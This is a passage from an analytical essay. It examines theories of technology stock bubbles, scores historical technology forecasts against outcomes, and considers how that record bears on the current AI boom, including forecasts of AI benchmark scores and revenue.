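- Pure plays, which are companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology and whose shares investors can buy. Tesla is a pure play on electric cars, but General Motors is not.
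- Novice investors. In the dot-com years, customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to buy shares with borrowed money than customers of the full-service broker Merrill Lynch.
- A strong narrative, often helped by a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public for the first time. Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, gave people much less to talk about.

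Goldfarb and Kirsch use these factors to score each technology from 0 to 8, and a higher score means a bubble is more likely. The scores rank technologies but are not probabilities, so a 4 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a bubble.

| Technology | What happened to investment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | RCA shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932 | Unclear business model and widely traded shares |
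| Telephone | American Bell shares rose from $145 in 1881 to $296 in 1883 and fell to $150 in 1884 | Few people could buy the earliest shares, and Bell's patents later settled who would profit |
| Electric arc lighting, London | A bubble in 1882 | Small investors could easily trade the shares |
| Electric arc lighting, Cleveland | No bubble | Wealthy local people held the shares and rarely traded them |
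| Laser and polyester | No boom and bust | No event or plausible story to draw investors together |

Goldfarb and Kirsch also found no speculation in insulin, although it saved the lives of many children. A technology can therefore be extremely valuable without producing a bubble.

Arc lighting is Goldfarb and Kirsch's best example because Cleveland and London had the same technology. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with 12 lamps in April 1879, and local business people who knew him or his backers funded the company. About 40 dubious lighting ventures also tried to raise money there, apparently with little success. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and let traders settle their accounts every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't yet pay for. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882.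 In mid-May, the shares of the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch think the bubble and the law that followed it held back electric lighting in London into the 1890s. But the cities also differed in other ways, including the monopoly rights that the British government granted to lighting companies, so the bubble and the law may not explain all of the delay.

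The dot-com boom had all four factors. The Fifth Generation had a powerful narrative and plenty of uncertainty, but nobody could buy shares in ICOT, and it produced no bubble of its own. Expert systems fell in between, since investors could buy shares in a few specialist vendors but most of the public had never used the product.

*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Goldfarb and Kirsch's university, says the factors help separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance". Goldfarb and Kirsch are more cautious in the book, where they write that a bubble may not form even when all the factors are present and discuss technologies that should have had bubbles but didn't. They deny claiming that any factor is necessary, but they also call uncertainty necessary for a boom and bust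 and say that a bubble is impossible without a pure play.

A bigger difficulty is that if an episode counts as a bubble only when novices and a narrative are present, finding them in bubbles is partly a matter of definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch reduce this problem by measuring price movements separately and by fixing their framework before applying it to the 30 recent technologies.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, provides some support from a different sample of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical and more visible to the public, which roughly matches the factors of uncertainty and narrative. They were also larger for products with more potential to gain value from other products and services developed around them.

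### Pástor and Veronesi's rival account

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that share prices can rise and fall in this way without anyone being foolish. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will raise or lower the economy's average productivity. People try it on a small scale and revise their estimate from the results. Because they can't reverse a decision to adopt it throughout the economy, they do so only if the estimated gain is large enough to cover the cost of converting and the risk of being wrong. In the standard version of the model, normal output is about 12% of capital a year, and people adopt the technology in the eighth year if they think it will add at least four percentage points.

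When a technology is new, its failure would hurt only the few companies using it. Investors with a wide range of shares would hardly notice, so they demand little extra return for the risk. As adoption throughout the economy becomes likely, a disappointment would damage nearly every company at once, so investors demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

The dividend formula used earlier for the Dow illustrates this. The same $50 share has a $2 dividend, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 4%. Good news about the technology raises expected growth to 5%, and the price rises to $67. More good news raises expected growth to 5.5% but makes adoption so likely that investors now require a 10% return, and the price falls to $44 although all the news was good.

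Pástor and Veronesi also point to a selection bias. Historians study the technologies that people eventually adopted, but investors at the time couldn't know which those would be. In the model, investors never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return for their risk. The falls appear when someone looks back only at the successful revolutions.

In the internet boom, Pástor and Veronesi found several of the patterns they expected. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the whole market, doubled, and its volatility tripled. They found similar patterns in American railway shares, which became much more sensitive to the market in the 1850s and fell further than other shares up to 1857.

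### Evidence that separates the two accounts

The most direct way to test the model is to check its prediction that share prices start to fall while the new companies' profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that prices and profitability instead fell together in the dot-com crash.

Gutierrez and Ready also reran the model with Pástor and Veronesi's code. With the standard settings, prices boomed and crashed only if people had to decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology completely or not at all. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption ever to immediate adoption, so the risk rises suddenly. When people could choose the date, each piece of news only brought adoption a little closer, and prices rose steadily throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had described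 the two versions as very similar, but for the version with a flexible date, which is more realistic, they reported the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value, which can fall while prices rise. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a bubble in that version only with settings they considered implausible.

This is strong evidence against the 2009 model, but it doesn't rule out a simpler rational explanation. The earlier $50 share price assumed that dividends were certain to grow by 4%. If they were equally likely to grow by 2% or 6%, the share would be worth $33 at the lower rate and $100 at the higher one, so a reasonable price would be the average, $67. Uncertainty raises the price by a third even though average expected growth is still 4%. If growth then turns out to be 2%, the price halves. Pástor and Veronesi made a similar argument about the Nasdaq in 2006, and it fits a crash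 in which profits fell.

Evidence about who bought the shares favours Goldfarb and Kirsch. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that younger fund managers held more technology shares than older ones around the peak, relative to what was normal for their type of fund. Younger managers, unlike older ones, tended to buy after prices had risen. Reasonable uncertainty about the internet doesn't explain this difference by age.

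Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients, also held a lot of technology shares. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that the funds avoided much of the crash by cutting their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell. This suggests that some professionals knew prices were too high and expected to sell before prices fell, though they may have just been better at judging companies.

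Laboratory experiments also count against a purely rational account. Goldfarb and Kirsch cite a 1988 study in which bubbles formed even though participants had no uncertainty about the asset's fundamental value, only about what other people would pay for it. This is a problem for any theory that explains bubbles entirely by uncertainty about a technology.

Wang and Chen, however, cite research from 2019 which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lead to lower returns on average. If every sharp rise were a mistake, buyers should lose on average. Uncertainty could justify some of the high price of dot-com shares and inexperienced buyers could account for the rest, but nobody has a reliable way to tell how much each contributed.

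Someone who pays $67 for a share whose value is uncertain has not forecast that it will stay at $67, and a fall to $33 doesn't prove that the purchase was unreasonable. Walter Piecyk's claim about Qualcomm can be scored as a forecast, because he published a price of $1,000 and a date.

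## Base rates from the four booms and from larger studies

A few dozen forecasts from four well-known booms are a weak basis for a base rate. Several researchers have scored larger collections of technology forecasts and found hit rates ranging from 14% to 76%. The rates differ partly because the researchers disagreed about what to count as right.

### Fewer than half came true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

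The main weakness is the scoring rule, which counts a prediction from 1900 as a success even if it was still "in the process of fulfilment" in the 1970s. Anyone who had acted on that prediction would have waited at least 70 years. A rule with deadlines would have given a lower success rate.

The most famous list of technology forecasts dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of eight technologists and futurists grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), the judges used a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Okay" down to "What?", and a forecast passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed. The judges gave high grades to the forecasts about business computing and satellite broadcasts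 to the home, and low grades to those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. That is encouraging, but most of the 100 forecasts were only that something would exist or be in use by 2000. None of the examples above is about how many people would buy it, which forecasters in the four booms had the most trouble predicting.

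Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the judgements that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one equal a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

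Nobody knows how hard the 100 forecasts were, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts the same questions. Some, such as the one about new ways of keeping fit, were also too vague to grade consistently. The overall result doesn't seem to depend much on who graded the forecasts, though. A futurist who was surprised by the low score regraded the list for the blog Hinesight and got results "not much different".

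### Forecasts scored by their dates

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

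Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but numerical methods were better at predicting when it would happen.

The sample came from a project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the sample size as 310 verified forecasts. A later extension started with 2,092 forecasts that were specific enough to check, but the team could verify only 1,055. Confirming that something happened is often easier than proving that it didn't, so the unverified forecasts may contain more failures. Even with the larger sample, the team could not build a model that predicted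 which forecasts would succeed.

The 30% rule is more lenient on market forecasts than it looks. If a market grows by 30% a year, a ten-year forecast of its size that comes true three years late still counts as a success, even though it was 2.2 times the actual figure in the target year.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, then paid for a study of longer-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents that included United Nations reports, NASA plans and Kahn and Wiener's book. Mullins could verify 435 of them and counted 152 (35%) as successes. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 19% (17 of 91) for economic ones.

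These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Mullins was one of Fye's co-authors and used the same 30% rule, but got 37% for long-range technology forecasts, compared with 14% in the earlier study. Mullins also found that the horizon made no difference beyond ten years. The most obvious explanation is that the two studies used different documents. If so, the choice of documents can more than double a base rate.

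Mullins's comparison of methods is shaky for the same reason. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. That study predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, but by one calculation such a guess would succeed 21% of the time, and the experts scored 17%. The statistical test could not show that the experts were worse than guessing, but that doesn't mean they were better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the guessing rate unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. One reason is that Mullins treats every forecast as a prediction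 of when something will first happen, which gives odd results for forecasts of quantities such as population.

Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's study, however, this finding covers only 236 forecasts that eventually came true. Another 187 have no date to compare, and any that predicted an event that never happened were too early. Forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic overall than the finding suggests.

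### Military technology

Kott and Perconti found by far the highest hit rate. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

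Kott and Perconti found a pattern that matches Albright's. They quote his explanation that computing and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

The threshold for success was low. A statement counted as entirely true if any country had a tested system, or if anybody was selling one or using one experimentally. By that standard, ICOT's parallel machines would probably count as a success. Some statements also contradicted each other. One source said that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted one on an aircraft, so at least one of the two statements had to be wrong and the other had a good chance of being right.

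Other choices probably raised the score. Kott and Perconti, who work for the Army's own research laboratory, left out vague statements and dropped the original authors' caveats. They also did not count important technologies that no one had predicted, which they call the study's most profound limitation. They marked the forecasts in 2018, two years early, but this should have lowered the score if anything.

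They cite a smaller study in which researchers in 1981 listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, and experts predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

### Newer tests

The studies discussed so far used forecasts collected afterwards. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasting) answered 172 questions on a schedule fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 to be settled. The two groups did about equally well, and both clearly beat members of the public. But as individuals they did not beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more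 accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

The same people made errors in opposite directions. They underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI systems achieved this in July 2025. They overestimated machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected these to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million, so the forecasts were about 32 and 60 times too high.

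Studies like this are still rare. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) looked for forecasts of new research topics that someone had fixed in advance and later judged. The closest case it found was a study by Khanbayov and Kurban, who set their criteria on data up to 2021 and tested them on 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they picked, 27% emerged, twice the 13.5% rate for all topics.

The advantage of numerical methods has also been tested less than one might expect. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed 327 articles on extending trends and kept only the 25 that described their methods and data clearly and tested their forecasts on data not used to make them.

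### How much depends on the scorer

| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| 100 innovations for 2000, all fields | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| The same list, computers and communications | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 80% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead (2013 study) | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
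| Technology, 11 or more years ahead (2013 study) | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Technology, 10 or more years ahead (2018 study) | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Military technology for 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | 76% (average mark) |

Who does the scoring can affect the result even more than the rule they use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence and found that 7% were right. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan had mostly made very cautious predictions and bet against other people's rash ones.

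### The forecasts from the four booms in one table

The next table puts together 68 forecasts from the earlier sections. To avoid choosing them by their results, it follows these rules:

- It covers forecasts made before 2008. This leaves out the later smartphone forecasts and Forrester's 2008 forecast of online sales.
- It leaves out the sceptics. A doubt comes true when a promise fails, so a hit rate that mixed the two would mean little.
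- It leaves out ICOT's research targets, the untraced forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers, and the older mobile forecasts that Tim Kelly chose as examples of "getting it wrong".
- A sales forecast counts once, under market size, and not again under timing.
- The 25% margin for partly right figures still applies to adoption and market size, but a forecast of share prices that got the direction wrong is simply wrong.
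- Where the outcome is uncertain, the log error uses the best single estimate. For IRD this is worldwide sales by AI vendors, and for the 600 million mobile data users it is the middle of the likely range.

| Boom | Kind of claim | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Median log error | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Capability | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Expert systems | Adoption | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
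| Expert systems | Market size | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.05 to 1.48 |
| Expert systems | Timing | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Expert systems | Winners and returns | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Expert systems | Wider effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Fifth Generation | Capability | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Fifth Generation | Adoption | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Fifth Generation | Winners and returns | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
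| Fifth Generation | Wider effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Dot-coms | Adoption | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.81 | 0 to 2.78 |
| Dot-coms | Market size | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | −0.58 to 0.48 |
| Dot-coms | Winners and returns | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.52 |
| Dot-coms | Wider effects | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Mobile | Capability | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Mobile | Adoption | 0 | 2 | 12 | −0.36 | −1.74 to 0.48 |
| Mobile | Market size | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.24 | −0.56 to 0.08 |
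| Mobile | Timing | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Mobile | Winners and returns | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Mobile | Wider effects | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The log errors cover only forecasts that have numbers for both the prediction and the outcome. For dot-com winners and returns, these are the eight forecasts of share prices.

Eight of the 68 forecasts were right and nine were partly right, so a quarter were at least partly right. The rate varied widely by type of claim. Five of the six capability claims were at least partly right, compared with four of 21 on adoption, three of 20 on market size and one of 13 on winners and returns. Only eight forecasts were about timing or wider effects.

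Of the 36 forecasts of adoption and market size that have a log error, 15 (42%) came within a factor of two of the outcome and six (17%) came within 25%. The typical error, ignoring direction, was a factor of 2.3.

The median log error of those 36 forecasts is almost exactly zero because two groups with opposite biases happen to balance. All seven expert systems forecasts were too high, and 13 of the 16 mobile forecasts were too low.

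### How little four booms can prove

Forecasters mostly expected too much in three of the four computing booms, with mobile as the exception. That is a raw rate of 75%, but with only four cases, chance could have shifted it a lot.

A standard way to allow for this is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. In effect, it adds half a success and half a failure to the record before calculating the rate:

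estimated rate = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1) = 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.70

The same method gives a beta distribution for the rate of overshooting, with parameters 3.5 and 1.5. Its middle 95% runs from 0.28 to 0.97, so the four booms are consistent with forecasters overshooting in fewer than a third of booms or in nearly all of them.

Even this estimate depends on counting the booms as four separate cases. If the closely related expert systems and Fifth Generation booms count as one, the record is two out of three, the estimate falls to 0.63, and the range widens to 0.18–0.96.

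Counting individual forecasts helps less than one might hope, because those from the same boom tend to go wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information:

effective number = forecasts ÷ (1 + (forecasts per boom − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the errors within a boom are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With 40 forecasts spread evenly over four booms and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 40 ÷ 5.5, or about 7. Collecting more forecasts from the same four booms would hardly help, since at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 8.

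Of the 36 forecasts with log errors, seven come from expert systems, 13 from the dot-com years, 16 from mobile and none from the Fifth Generation. At a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as five independent forecasts. The share of forecasts within a factor of two would plausibly be between 27% and 58% if all 36 were independent, but the range widens to between 10% and 80% with only five.

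The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and three booms are too few to estimate it well. It may be too low for the direction of the errors, which was nearly uniform in two of the booms. But it may be too high for their size, because the share of forecasts within a factor of two was similar in all three (43% for expert systems, 46% for the dot-coms and 38% for mobile). The range of 10% to 80% is therefore probably too wide, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

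### Which rates survive a change of reference class

The table shows the base rates with each boom removed in turn, since a base rate that depends on one boom should change without it. It also shows them for other reference classes, including one that counts each of the 23 forecasters once, using their median error, so that Forrester and Jupiter don't count five times each.

| Forecasts included | Number | Within a factor of two | Typical error (factor) | Median forecast ratio |
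|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 42% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Without expert systems | 29 | 41% | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Without dot-coms | 23 | 39% | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| Without mobile | 20 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One result per forecaster | 23 | 30% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Market size only | 19 | 47% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Adoption only | 17 | 35% | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Up to 3 years ahead | 10 | 70% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 or 5 years ahead | 15 | 27% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
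| 6 or more years ahead | 11 | 36% | 3.6 | 0.83 |

Whether the median forecast was too high or too low depends on which booms are included. Without mobile, it was 1.6 times too high, and without expert systems, it was well below the outcome. Someone who had studied only the AI booms and the dot-coms would have lowered every forecast of mobile subscribers, making most of them less accurate. At the level of whole booms, dropping mobile raises the estimated chance of overshooting from 70% to 88%, and dropping any other boom lowers it to 63%.

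The size of the error changes much less when any one boom is left out. Depending on which boom is omitted, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, between 39% and 45% of forecasts came within a factor of two, and between 15% and 17% came within 25%.

Accuracy depended more on how far ahead a forecast looked than on which boom it came from. Seven of the ten forecasts made up to three years ahead came within a factor of two, compared with eight of the 26 made further ahead. Nine of the ten shorter-range forecasts came from Harmon, Forrester and Jupiter, so the 70% rate mostly describes those three forecasters. But Fye and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, so the difference is more credible than the exact figure.

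The good record on capability depends heavily on the Fifth Generation. Three of the six claims come from its Japanese planners, who were right about things like portable computers, and only two of the other three claims were right. The larger studies give better reason to trust capability claims, since forecasts about computing and information technology did best in both Albright's collection and Kott and Perconti's. But those forecasts were mostly about what would exist after 20 or 30 years, so their success is weak evidence for a claim that a machine will be able to do something in three years.

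The poor record on winners and returns is even more fragile. Ten of its 13 forecasts come from the dot-com years, including several famous failures. One of the other three was right, but three forecasts are too few to establish a rate.

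## Whether the record applies to the AI boom

In December, Fortune (2025) called "Are we in an AI bubble?" the question that business leaders and investors were asking most. Most of them thought the answer was yes, including many who were optimistic about AI. But the question concerns only winners and returns, one of the five kinds of claim. Even if people were certain that AI was in a bubble, they still wouldn't know whether AI models will keep improving or how many people will use them.

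### Comparisons with earlier booms

By October 2025 the IMF, the Bank of England and several large banks had warned that valuations were reaching levels last seen around the dot-com crash. West Coast optimists in the US replied that a bubble in industrial investment is good and only a bubble in financial speculation is bad. Thornhill (2025), in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, thinks AI is probably both kinds. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that no earlier American bubble had so many powerful backers, and that AI's backers are all betting that superintelligence will arrive soon.

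Brent Goldfarb applied his and David Kirsch's bubble test to AI for *WIRED* in 2025 and gave it 8 out of 8. He found all four factors present: uncertainty about who will profit, pure plays, novice investors and a powerful story. The closest matches were aviation and broadcast radio, whose shares crashed in 1929. However, Goldfarb was applying his own test, and it leaves room for judgement. Radio and aviation also changed the world, so the comparison is a reason to worry about share prices but weak evidence about whether AI will work.

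Senator compares the technologies themselves. Expert systems held knowledge that engineers had written down by hand, while large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn theirs from text on the internet. Companies and investors put roughly $1 billion into expert systems in 1985 and more than $252 billion into AI in 2024. Even after inflation, that is more than 85 times as much. Senator names three ways a boom can end:

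- Disillusionment: the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and the money disappears, as happened to expert systems.
- Realism: the bubble deflates slowly, and people learn to use the technology as one component of larger systems.
- Explosion: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

Senator hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the extremes. But each label describes a whole boom as having a single ending. The internet was an explosion for its users and a disillusionment for most people who bought shares in early 2000. Sales of AI software more than doubled during the years that Senator counts as the disillusionment with expert systems. The AI boom could likewise end differently for its users and its investors.

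Wang and Chen avoid this problem by dividing the industry into layers. Chip makers have real sales. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centres in one quarter of its 2027 financial year. Wang and Chen see more danger in the valuations of private model developers, in application companies with thin profits, and in speculative data centres. A data-centre developer might borrow for many years to house chips that become obsolete much sooner, which resembles what happened with optical fibre. Investors could misread even Nvidia's sales if customers are ordering twice what they need because chips are scarce. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

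Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, tested whether patterns in scientific citations and share indices from 1994 to 2001 carried over to 2017–2024. The patterns did not carry over, which the researchers interpret to mean that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble at all. Their model was based on only one earlier bubble, so it can hardly distinguish between these two possibilities.

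*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which progress in one technology helps related ones grow. When investment is too high, the model produces chaotic booms and busts. It reproduces the pattern of trading in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. The model explains how a new AI winter could happen but can't predict when.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) criticises people who are certain that AI will transform the world because computing has improved exponentially for decades. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a similar trend and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics' curves can fail too: in 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

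Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about history and about what intelligence is, and that technical evidence can't settle these differences. This is a strong argument against claiming certainty about the distant future, but a forecast of next year's test scores can be checked without settling them.

### Forecasts of what AI could do

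Forecasters in 2022 expected less progress in AI than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters how AI would perform at the Mathematical Olympiad and on three written tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts. On average across the four, specialists gave the progress that occurred a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%. The same improvements in AI models lay behind all four results, so the surprises were not independent.

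Forecasts from late 2024 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. They were an enthusiastic group, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Figure when they forecast | Median forecast | Actual figure | Forecast ratio |
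|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Yearly revenue of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
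| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 3.2 |

All five forecasts of test scores came within 25% of the result, so they count as partial hits under the rule used for the earlier booms. Judging them by ratio makes them look slightly more accurate than they were, because most of these scores can't exceed 100%. On Cybench, for example, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the models gained 47. But on every test, the forecast was much closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been.

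*AI 2027*, a bolder scenario published in April 2025, has AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence, all during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, reviewed its first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

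AI improved surprisingly fast in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March, the leading models scored under 1%. In November one model scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup and 100% on a nonstandard one. AI has also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. These results show that AI's abilities aren't limited to promotional demonstrations, though they don't change any forecaster's hit rate because they aren't forecasts.

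Test scores remain an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback, unlike real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code. This difference matters for the best-known dated forecast of the boom, made by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

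*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves that forecast open. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as too early to settle and one as wrong. The one rated wrong is Aschenbrenner's prediction that freely available models would fade. By mid-2026, Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models. A reader objected that a gap of three to six months is still large, so whether the prediction failed depends partly on what "fade" means.

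The longest record of AI forecasts comes from an annual industry review. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, of which it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Two-thirds were at least partly right, compared with a quarter of the forecasts from the four earlier booms. But these predictions looked only a year ahead, and the people who made them also graded them. Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too soon.

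The results by subject look more like those from earlier booms. With partial hits counted as half, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, 63% on research and 38% on investment. The investment figure is weak evidence alone because it covers only four predictions, but forecasters also did badly on returns in the earlier booms.

### Revenue and spending

Forecasters in the 2024 survey underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. The forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence answered the same questions and also greatly underestimated revenue, despite somewhat overestimating test scores. Part of the survey's error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Their revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents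 had expected it to double or triple.

*AI 2027* came closer. It forecast that OpenAI's yearly revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. For 2026, it forecast that the leading AI company would reach revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion. One of the people who graded the scenario later wrote, in a comment on the website Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's forecasts.

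Aschenbrenner's essay sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly $45 billion a year in the spring of 2026, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which made the essay's figure look far too high. But their combined revenue was about seven times the $6.4 billion of late 2024. When revenue grows this quickly, a forecast that gets the date wrong by a few months can look as if it got the amount wrong by a factor of two.

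Spending has grown quickly too, and in some layers of the industry it has grown faster than revenue, according to Wang and Chen. They give a condition for such spending to pay off:

yearly AI revenue ≥ investment ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

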